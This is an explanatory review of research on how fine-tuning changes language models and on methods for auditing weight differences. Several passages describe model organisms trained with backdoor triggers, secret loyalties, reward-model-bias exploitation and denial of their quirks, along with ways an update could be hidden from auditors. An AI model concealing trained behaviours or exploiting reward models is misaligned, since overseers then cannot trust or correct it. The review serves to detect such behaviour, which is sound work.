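Many layers contributed little or nothing to this total. Li and colleagues measured how concentrated it was using normalised entropy, which is 0 if one layer has the whole total and 1 if all layers have equal shares. The EAP scores gave values of 0.40 to 0.74. In a 16-layer model, 0.5 corresponds to an equal split among four layers. Attention changes gave higher values, partly because the EAP measure counts a layer as zero if it has no edge in the top 400, whereas the attention measure counts even tiny changes.

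The layers with the largest attention changes often did not have the highest EAP scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change correlates only weakly with causal importance, but they give no coefficient. In a 16-layer model, a correlation across layers must exceed about 0.5 to differ significantly from zero, so researchers could easily miss a moderate one.

Their appendices do give correlations for two other questions:

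- Replacing the "mask" token in corrupted prompts with "neutral", "blank" or "abc" gave edge scores with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.72 with the originals. This was for sentiment classification in GPT-2 Small. The scores therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of token.
- Across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, the overlap between their important components had a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small with the performance lost on one task after fine-tuning on the other. The other three models also showed a positive correlation.

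Based on the second result, the researchers froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest on one task and tested the model on the other. In all nine cases, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. However, freezing any large set of components limits how much fine-tuning can change a model. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen components would show whether the shared ones matter in particular.

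#### What the edge scores measure

Two checks support the choice of edges. Setting the contributions of all but the top 400 edges to zero preserved at least 90% of task performance. Replacing the contributions of those 400 edges with values from the corrupted prompt lowered performance by 79% to 86%, while doing the same to 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%.

Corrupting 400 random edges in Llama 2 7B lowered performance by 52% to 58%, which is surprisingly large given that these are fewer than one in a thousand of the model's edges. The intervention may disrupt more of the model than the edges it targets.

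A more basic problem is that EAP measures what the fine-tuned model uses, which can differ from what fine-tuning added. A head that finds the relevant sentence in a passage could get a high score even if it worked just as well in the base model and training left it untouched. The study therefore suggests that the components a model relies on are often not those that changed most. It does not test whether the largest changes produced the improvement, which would require patching between the base and fine-tuned models or moving parts of the weight delta.

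### Adding and removing parts of a medical update

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) takes the second approach with two medical models. MedGemma-4B-IT derives from Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B derives from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers tested both pairs on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions. MedGemma answered 58.2% correctly and Gemma 49.8%, a difference of 153 questions. HuatuoGPT beat Qwen by 4.5 percentage points, or 82 questions.

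For a partly updated model, the retained share of the gain is

(its score − base score) / (medical model's score − base score)

so the base model scores 0 and the medical model scores 1. Adding all the attention and MLP deltas to the base retained 0.974 of the gain for Gemma and 1.183 for Qwen. The second figure means that the rebuilt model answered about 15 more questions correctly than HuatuoGPT itself. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.962 to 1.547, includes 1.

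Neither result gives much evidence about where the medical gain resides. Adding the entire difference between two models recreates the fine-tuned one, which scores 1 by definition. These experiments left out only the embeddings, normalisation weights and output matrix, along with Gemma's image encoder, so they mainly show that those parts contribute little to the gain. Half of the update (t = 0.5) already retained 0.863 of the gain for Gemma and 0.866 for Qwen, so the score does not rise in proportion to the size of the change.

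#### Which matrices changed most?

In the Qwen pair, the MLP matrices account for 87.8% of the squared norm of ΔW, which the researchers call update energy. This share is large mainly because the same matrices contain 87.4% of the parameters compared. The average squared change per parameter was almost the same in the MLP and in attention.

In the Gemma pair, the MLP has 83.3% of the parameters but only 65.0% of the squared norm of the weight change. The root-mean-square change was about 1.6 times as large for attention parameters as for MLP parameters. Which part changed most therefore depends on whether we rank by total squared norm or by change per parameter.

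The table shows how much of the medical gain the base model acquired when given different parts of the update at full strength. Each figure for random selection is the average of ten random selections of whole matrices.

| Part of ΔW added to the base model | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and MLP matrices | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, with as many parameters as the MLP | 0.814 | 1.115 |
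| Random, with the same squared norm as the MLP | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Attention | 0.359 | 0.341 |
| Attention and MLP down matrices | 0.510 | 0.841 |
| Random, with as many parameters as the previous row | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| Random, with the same squared norm as attention and down | 0.416 | 0.660 |

The MLP update retained more of the gain than the attention update in both pairs, even though Gemma's attention changed more per parameter. Total squared norm was a better guide in Gemma, where the MLP had 65% of it and about the same share of the two parts' combined gain. It was less accurate for Qwen, where attention had only 12% of the squared norm but a quarter of the combined gain.

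#### Do the random controls rule out a special role for the MLP?

Random selections of matrices with as many parameters as the MLP did better than the MLP itself. The researchers conclude that the medical gain is not unique to any of the broad groups of matrices they tested. The MLP's success may simply reflect how much of the update it contains.

These controls are weaker than they appear because they consist mostly of MLP matrices. In Gemma, attention has only 16.7% of the parameters, so any selection of 83.3% of them must include at least 80% of the MLP, even if it also includes every attention matrix. For Qwen, the minimum is about 86%. The comparison shows that exchanging a small part of the MLP update for attention does no harm, but not that the gain would appear without the MLP.

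Random selections matched by squared norm can vary more in Gemma, where they could leave out up to 54% of the MLP's squared norm. These selections retained less of the gain than the MLP did (0.563 against 0.699), but their results varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

A smaller part of the update gives a more informative comparison. In Qwen, attention and the down matrices together retained 0.841, while the best of 20 random selections that matched them in parameters or squared norm retained 0.817. So the choice of matrices seems to matter somewhat, even when the amount of change is the same.

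#### Removing parts from the medical models

The researchers also started with the complete update and removed one part at a time. Removing the MLP update left 0.359 of the gain in Gemma and 0.293 in Qwen, while removing the attention update left 0.699 in Gemma and 0.756 in Qwen.

This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the complete update contains only attention and MLP matrices. Removing attention from it should therefore leave the same model as adding the MLP update to the base. The two figures match for Gemma, but for Qwen one is 0.756 and the other 1.024, a difference of about 22 questions. This may be because the two runs used different embeddings or normalisation weights. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, small differences between the Qwen results are weak evidence.

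The researchers tested whether removing one part of the update could undo unwanted side effects. For each pair, they selected non-medical tests on which the medical model had lost at least two percentage points. Removing the MLP update recovered 59% of the losses in Gemma and 99% in Qwen, but it also removed most of the medical gain. Removing the attention update preserved more of the gain but recovered only 28% and 39% of the losses. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because the researchers chose tests on which scores had fallen. Across all the non-medical tests, MedGemma scored slightly higher than Gemma.

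A test of sufficiency can mislead when applied to a single type of matrix. Adding only the updates to Qwen's down matrices retained 0.512 of the gain, but adding every update except those retained 1.159, almost as much as the complete update. The other matrices could evidently make up for their absence, so the first result does not show that the down matrices carry half of the gain. Size did not predict effect here either. Of the three MLP types, the gate matrices had the largest squared norm and the down matrices the smallest, but the order of their effects was the reverse. Their shares of the total squared norm differed little, however, ranging from 28.2% to 30.6%.

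#### Changed units and active units

At a finer scale, the researchers compared individual hidden units in the MLPs of Gemma and MedGemma. They measured each unit's drift as the average absolute difference between its activations in the two models. They estimated its importance by multiplying the size of its activation in MedGemma by the length of its column in the down matrix.

On medical questions, about 35 of the 100 units with the most drift were also among the 100 most important. Chance alone would produce almost no overlap among nearly 350,000 units. But drift and importance are not independent, because a unit with large activations has more room to change. Importance was also only estimated, since nobody switched the units off to test their causal effect. About 88 of the 100 most important units for medical questions were also among the top 100 for the non-medical tests that had got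 worse, so most of them do not appear to be specifically medical.

### Does the total amount of change predict forgetting?

Even if the size of a change is a poor guide to which part matters, it may still predict how strongly fine-tuning affects the whole model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on a new task.

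The researchers compared the measures in an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even number, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They then fine-tuned the classifier on digits alone, using either SFT or RL, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

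The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains for each measure.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of outputs, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of outputs, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, with more weight on parameters that affect the old task | 0.58 |
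| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

Output divergence on the new task was therefore a much better predictor than weight or activation change. How that divergence is measured also matters, since the Euclidean distance between outputs did no better than the internal measures.

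An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the idea that the divergence affects forgetting. For each picture, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the base model's predictions. If the base model gives 4 three times the probability of 8 for a picture of an even digit, this distribution keeps that ratio and removes only the odd digits. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, while SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more. The closer labels probably also led to smaller changes inside the network, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of output divergence from the effects of other changes.

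There is less evidence for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on six general benchmarks. KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They report the fits for weight and activation change only for the small classifier, so the ranking in the table may not hold for language models.

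They also compared two language models, one trained with SFT and one with RL, that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. On unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model's representations had a similarity of 0.94 to the base model's, and the SFT model's only 0.56, measured by a variant of CKA that considers only each text's nearest neighbours. Much of the change in the SFT model's representations was therefore unnecessary for its gain in accuracy.

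### Many small changes can have a large effect

An early study of preference training found a large change in behaviour, although no part of the weights had clearly changed more than the rest. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, to produce less toxic text, using the preference method DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

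Lee and colleagues report that every weight matrix kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. That alone would allow a relative weight change of up to 14%, which would be large for preference training. They also report an average "norm difference" below 0.00001 for all but the output matrix. This suggests a much smaller change, provided they mean the norm of the weight change and not the difference between the two matrices' norms.

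To explain the effect, they trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final residual stream. They took the classifier's weights as a toxicity direction and looked for MLP hidden units that write along it. Each unit adds its output vector, multiplied by the unit's activation, to the residual stream. Subtracting one of these units' output vectors from the final layer lowered toxicity to 0.305.

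DPO hardly altered these toxic units, but they became less active because the residual stream had shifted before reaching them. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in many units in earlier layers.

Small changes to many units can add up, even when those units are inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive unit a slightly negative activation, say −0.1. If training moves that unit's output vector by −0.01 along some direction, the unit adds an extra 0.001 to the residual stream along that direction. A thousand units that change this way together shift the residual stream by 1. A layer-by-layer search for the largest weight change could easily miss this, because no single unit changed much.

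The researchers then multiplied the input weights of seven toxic units by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458. They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's capacity for toxic text without removing it. The experiment shows that the units can still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO works by making them less active, because amplifying toxic units might make almost any model more toxic.

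#### A later test of the toxic units

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation by activation patching in GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each base model, they selected the 256 hidden units most closely aligned with the toxicity direction. They set these units' activations to their post-DPO averages and left the rest of the model alone. The table shows the toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the earlier study used. The last column shows the result of a broader patch.

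| Model | Base | After DPO | 256 toxic units patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the toxic units reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models, so lower activity in these units explains at most part of the effect. The finding that many small changes add up still holds, and it applies more widely than the original account suggested. Yang and colleagues report that DPO shifted activations throughout the MLPs. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all units contributed less along the toxicity direction, and nearly all the others contributed more. These opposing changes largely cancel, leaving a net reduction.

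### When transplanting the changed parts does work

In the broader patch in the last column, patching the changed parts also produced the new behaviour. Yang and colleagues took the units whose contribution along the toxicity direction had fallen and sorted them into four groups, according to whether the unit's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was originally positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. It achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma.

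This success does not show that the behaviour comes from a small part of the model, because the four groups contain over 50,000 units in GPT-2 Medium. The patch could outperform DPO because it copied the changes that reduce toxicity and left out those that increase it. But it also made GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap less with the real text, with a score of 0.170 compared with 0.193 for the base model and 0.195 after DPO.

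This patch differs from the less successful ones in how the researchers measured change. They counted only movement along a direction linked to the behaviour, so their measure depends on both the angle θ and the size of Δ. The 256 toxic units had the right direction but were chosen without regard to how much they had changed. Attention divergence and relative weight change measure size but ignore direction.

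Changes in the outputs avoid much of this problem because they are already changes in behaviour. That may be why KL divergence predicted forgetting so well in the small classifier. It may also explain why Meng and colleagues recovered roughly the RL model's accuracy by replacing only the tokens where the base and RL models diverged most.

A transplant can also work because it contains most of the update, as with the medical MLPs, so smaller parts provide better evidence. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), cited by Li and colleagues, found that a small, localised subset of parameters can be enough to capture a task-specific skill, but that subset need not be the one that changed most. In BERT's middle layers, attention barely changed, yet restoring a single layer's original weights still altered the final representation.

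Comparing changes of equal size can separate the effect of the kind of change from that of its amount. In DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the diagonal part of ΔW reduced accuracy about four times as much as removing a random component of the same norm. A similar control could test directly whether the layers that change most produce the new behaviour. Researchers would transplant the few layers that changed most from the fine-tuned model into the base model, then compare the result with transplanting a separate set of layers whose weight changes have the same total squared norm. They would also run the comparison in reverse, removing each set of changes from the fine-tuned model.

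Measuring change along a relevant direction requires knowing which behaviour to look for. Yang and colleagues could build a toxicity classifier because they had trained the models to avoid toxic text. Someone who receives only the two sets of weights does not know what behaviour the training targeted.

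## Can the differences show what a model was trained to do?

An auditor cannot work out the purpose of a fine-tune from the size of the weight change. Suppose one fine-tune adds ΔW to the base weights and another subtracts the same ΔW. Both have the same relative weight change, RMS change and effective rank. But if the first makes the model refuse more requests, the second will probably make it refuse fewer. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) sets up a real version of this problem, with pairs of models that share their prompts, harmless examples, random seed and training settings. The models in each pair differ only in whether their target answers comply with harmful requests or refuse them. The paper uses the norm of ΔW as one of the baselines for its method.

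Researchers can learn what a change in the residual stream is about by translating its direction into words. In its last step, a model compares the residual stream with an output vector for each vocabulary item to compute that item's logit. Suppose these vectors are (2, 1) for "cake" and (−1, 2) for "court". Leaving aside the final normalisation, a change of (0.3, 0.1) raises the logit of "cake" by 0.7 and lowers that of "court" by 0.1. The opposite change has the same length, but it lowers the logit of "cake" and raises that of "court" by the same amounts.

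### Reading the average drift

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to text unrelated to the fine-tuning, using a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

1. Run both models on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.
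3. Average these differences over the texts, keeping the five positions separate.
4. Translate each average into words.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, which is called steering.

The average is a mean shift, the kind of change that CKA cannot detect. Averaging removes most of the drift that depends on the particular text. If each text adds a drift of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the average of these drifts over 10,000 texts has a length of only about 0.01. A drift of length 0.1 that all the texts share keeps its full length, so it stands out.

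Step 4 can use either the logit lens or Patchscope. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, much as in the "cake" example. Patchscope inserts a multiple of the vector into the last token of a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. Patchscope gave better results.

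Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour. The organisms came from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F.
- Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had also started to behave badly on other subjects. This spread is called emergent misalignment.
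- Six had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One had come to love cats after training on nothing but sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

For the cat model, Patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With steering, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced an answer about "cozy cat coffee". At the best of the five positions for each test model, an LLM grader judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

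To test whether these clues help an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, an agent without ADL saw the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers to the same 20 questions.

| Clues from ADL | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
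|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

According to the abstract, the agent with ADL is over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The ratio is that high mostly because the other agent so rarely reached a grade of 4. The lower threshold is also quite easy to reach, because naming the subject of the training, such as medicine, earns a 2 for the models that give bad advice. Without further prompts, the agent reliably recognised the bad advice or the odd behaviour in only three of those six models.

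### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of a text on another subject.

They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the average drift with the base model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they examined, and lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them. The drift therefore helped the models predict the fine-tuning documents but made two of them worse at predicting web text.

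The traces faded when the training data was less uniform. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added ordinary web text. Adding as few as 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B it removed them. With 40,000 added, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, so the agents may have failed partly because there was less to find.

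The researchers warn that narrow fine-tuning may be a poor stand-in for realistic training, which mixes many subjects and objectives. When they applied ADL to ordinary chat training, they found few or no traces. Models adapted to a specialist field gave intermediate results.

In another experiment, narrow training dominated the difference between two models even though the difference also included all the chat training. The model subtracted was the one from before chat training, instead of the chat model that the false-fact training had started from. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before.

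### Separating many features with crosscoders

ADL reduces each position to a single vector, so it can miss a change that occurs only in certain contexts. Crosscoders instead learn many directions at once. They extend sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The entries are called latents, and ideally each corresponds to a recognisable concept.

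A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same token, h and h′, and computes one shared list of strengths, z. It then reconstructs each activation with a separate matrix:

ĥ = Dz and ĥ′ = D′z.

Each latent therefore has one direction for the base model, d, and one for the fine-tuned model, d′. To find out which model uses it, researchers compare their lengths:

r = ‖d′‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖).

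A value near 0.5 means the models share the latent, while a value near 1 suggests that it belongs only to the fine-tuned model.

#### False differences

Many latents that seem specific to one model are artefacts of the training objective. The original crosscoders were trained with a penalty of z(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for each latent to keep z sparse. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of penalty causes shrinkage and latent decoupling.

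Shrinkage can make a weak direction vanish. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and its latent has an activation of 1. With a penalty weight of 0.6, the crosscoder chooses the base length b that minimises

(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b.

The minimum over lengths of zero or more is at b = 0. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the fine-tuned model. The true ratio r is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, but the learned ratio is 1, so the concept appears to be absent from the base model.

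In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept twice, with one latent for each model. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for a single shared latent and also 2 for two separate latents, so it does not favor the shared one. This may explain why the latents exclusive to one model often resemble those exclusive to the other, an observation from the crosscoder work of Lindsey and colleagues that Jacob and Santiago cite in their account of a two-week project on chat training.

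A later design, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of tokens. Lengths no longer shrink, and representing a concept twice uses up two of those latents. However, a narrow fine-tune may alter the activations only slightly or on only a few tokens. Reconstructing that change barely reduces the total error, so the limited latents go to frequent features that both models share.

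#### What Delta-Crosscoder changes

Kassem and colleagues made three changes to keep these small differences from being crowded out:

- They reserve 80% of the latents for features that the models do not share, with a separate quota of active places.
- They add a loss for the difference itself, ‖(h′ − h) − (D′ − D)z_Δ‖², where z_Δ is z with the shared latents set to zero. Shared latents cannot help to reduce this loss.
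- They let each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models over all the answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain the new behaviour.

They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four types that Minder and colleagues used. They steered each one with the three latents that had the most extreme length ratios. They counted a success if steering with a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated the latent most strongly also fitted that behaviour.

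Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. The paper reports four successes for each of two BatchTopK versions, which allowed 200 and 400 active latents, but elsewhere it lists five for the smaller version.

Steering with some of the latents also worked in the base model. Before steering, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and after steering it agreed that they do. In the models trained on bad advice, steering with one latent could either increase or decrease harmful answers. Another latent controlled refusals, and steering strongly with it made the models decline even harmless requests.

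Kassem and colleagues also compared their results with the best published ADL scores, using the same grading scale. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and bad advice, and both scored perfectly on the secret word. ADL did better on the cat model.

This comparison may favour Delta-Crosscoder, which by default includes the fine-tuning data in its own training text. The grader had to guess the subject of the fine-tuning data from the five texts that activated a latent most strongly, and some of those texts may have come from that data. A comparison using a version trained without the fine-tuning data would be fairer, and Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out does not change the results qualitatively.

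### Reading the weight delta

A weight delta can also be translated into words without running any prompts. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into pairs of input and output directions. For the two matrices that write to the residual stream (attention output and MLP down), the output directions lie in that stream, so they can be translated the same way as a drift vector.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) report that the strongest of these directions correspond to newly acquired behaviours. They monitor activations along them to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also translates the directions into tokens. It warns that someone could hide the real update by reordering the model's hidden units, so an auditor who suspects this would have to align the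 units first.

#### Keeping only the strongest direction

A more direct approach is to build a model from part of the update and question it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests this on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. The behaviours include deferring to users, opposing AI regulation and holding secret loyalties.

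Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models. Two learned it from synthetic documents that describe it, and two from example conversations that demonstrate it. Within each pair, one model learned through SFT to hide the behaviour, and the other learned to hide it through KTO, a preference method. All the training used low-rank adapters.

The method in *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest direction of every ΔW and adds it to the base model. An auditor then asks the new model 15 questions that invite it to describe its quirks. An agent based on GPT-5 reads the answers and proposes ten possible behaviours. The attempt succeeds if one of the ten is correct.

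This worked for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. Ordinary prompting works for about 40% of the models trained on conversations. One likely reason is that documents describe the model's behaviour, whereas conversations only demonstrate it. Even before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and the others only 10.5%.

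The researchers suggest that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession, but they acknowledge that they have not verified this. Most of the deltas they examined in one adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction contains at least half of the squared norm. An alternative explanation is that removing the other directions weakens the whole update, and the habit of denial may be more fragile than the behaviour. Scaling the complete update down to the same norm would test this alternative.

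A single direction is not enough when a model has learned many things. The researchers also tested a model that had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. With one direction per matrix, the agent identified none of the biases. With two or three, it identified three of a possible ten, since it was allowed only ten guesses. It suspected that reward models were involved only when it had three directions.

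#### Training a model to describe its own update

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT).

They first produced 4,760 small fine-tunes of the same base model. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt started with a secret three-digit code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these models so that each model, with the adapter added, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, except that the underlying model changes from example to example. The adapter can do well only by using whatever the fine-tuning has changed.

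For the other 100 models, a grader scored how closely the answers matched the true topics on a scale from 1 to 5. DIT scored 4.76 for Qwen3 4B, although the prompts did not contain the code. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. DIT scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a kind of trigger it had not been trained on. It also worked on adapters of higher rank and on full fine-tunes, though less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3 4B.

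DIT showed limits on a different task. Goel and colleagues took models that had each learned about one news event and trained a second DIT adapter on them to state the headline. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B.

| DIT adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on news events |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News events | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter was almost useless on the other task, so an auditor would need to know roughly what type of behaviour to look for before choosing one.

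DIT also failed to find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the secret code instead of the topic, it did not identify the code correctly in any of the 100 test models for any of the five base models. A model can reveal the topic just by producing its hidden behaviour, but to reveal the code it would have to work backwards from the circuit that recognises the code.

### Reading the outputs

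A new behaviour can raise the probabilities of related words even if it never appears in a model's answers. *Diff Mining*, the output-level method mentioned at the start, looks for these words by comparing the two models' predictions on ordinary text. At each position, it records the K tokens whose logits rose most between the models, and it counts how often each token is recorded. The recommended settings are K = 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. Because the method counts small increases, it can find words that neither model would be likely to write.

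A variant groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and computer code, it put the two subjects in separate groups. A third group consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Diff Mining did better than ADL when the false facts were mixed with ordinary text. It found more relevant tokens at every mixing ratio, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and the auditing agent scored higher when using it. However, all these models came from Qwen3 1.7B and learned the same false facts about baking, and the comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, which is weaker than the Patchscope version. These results don't yet show that reading outputs works better than reading activations in general.

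On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same 52 reward-model biases, the method also found more than singular-direction truncation did. The most frequent tokens were forms of "AI", and the list contained words related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, matches a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The choice of text also affected which words appeared. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

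A related word reveals little about the behaviour. Someone who saw "chocolate" without the list of biases would learn that chocolate matters, but not that the model adds it to recipes because it expects a reward. The truncation test was stricter because the agent had to state each bias, so the two results are not directly comparable.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, tests truncation and, separately, adversarial decoding, a method that reads outputs. Adversarial decoding amplifies the difference between two models' logits while generating text, so that suppressed words appear in the answer. On AuditBench, it performed as well as truncation. It also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the base model.

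Sometimes it may be enough to read the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model searching for differences performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically described the differences in more abstract terms. The agent without access to ADL did poorly, but it was examining models with narrow and sometimes hidden behaviours, which ordinary questions can easily miss.

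### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ADL | Activations of both models | Short passes over 10,000 texts, then steering and an agent |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations of both models | Training on about 200 million tokens for each pair |
| Singular-direction truncation | Weights of both models | A decomposition of each ΔW, then 15 prompts |
| DIT | Weights of the fine-tuned model, and an adapter made for its base | Thousands of labelled fine-tunes for each base and type of behaviour |
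| Diff Mining | Logits of both models | Short passes over about 1,000 texts |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits of the fine-tuned model and a reference | Generating answers with both |

Extensive preparation can be worthwhile if the result is reused. Once an adapter for DIT exists, questioning another fine-tune of the same base takes a single prompt, whereas a crosscoder has to be trained again for every new pair of models. Most online model services do not provide full logits, so in practice even Diff Mining is mainly useful to developers, auditors with special access, and people studying open models.

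### How often do the methods raise false alarms?

The published success rates mostly measure how often a method finds a behaviour that is present. An auditor also needs to know what the method reports when a model has no unusual behaviour, and there is little evidence on this.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% to 60% for the other crosscoders, but these figures count misses, meaning models for which a method found no useful latent. In most cases, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour, so an auditor would have had to test the other two and reject them as false leads.

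They also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The length ratios stayed between about 0.49 and 0.51, and no latent passed the causal tests. This is an easy test, because identical models have no differences for the added loss to explain. Comparing a base model with a version fine-tuned on neutral data would be more realistic, because the method might flag uninteresting differences as significant.

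*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores each vocabulary item by how strongly ΔW, the weight change from fine-tuning, acts on that token's vector. A backdoor trigger should stand out in these scores. But the scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflected the base model.

The remedy is to compare each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes. Suppose a common word scores 5.0, and its scores in the harmless fine-tunes average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. That puts it only half a standard deviation above its average. A rare word that scores 1.0, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the same fine-tunes, is six standard deviations above. Ranking by raw score would put the common word first, even though the rare word's score is more unusual.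 According to the paper, the method recovers a trigger with this step and nothing without it.

Diff Mining could benefit from the same correction. In the model with 52 biases, "calcium", "sodium" and "copper" count as evidence of a bias about chemical elements. They appeared among the most increased tokens at 7.2% to 7.7% of positions, but so did "for", "in" and "to". "Chocolate", at 12.5%, stands out more. Mixing ordinary web text into training also often put pornographic words among the increased tokens, which could lead an auditor to look for a behaviour that nobody had trained.

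The format of a question can produce false alarms as well. Every model in DIT's topic training had a hidden topic, so the adapter had no examples where the right answer was "none". The agent in the truncation study always made ten guesses, and at least nine were normally wrong. An auditor without the answer key would have to check all ten.

### Broad chat training and reinforcement learning

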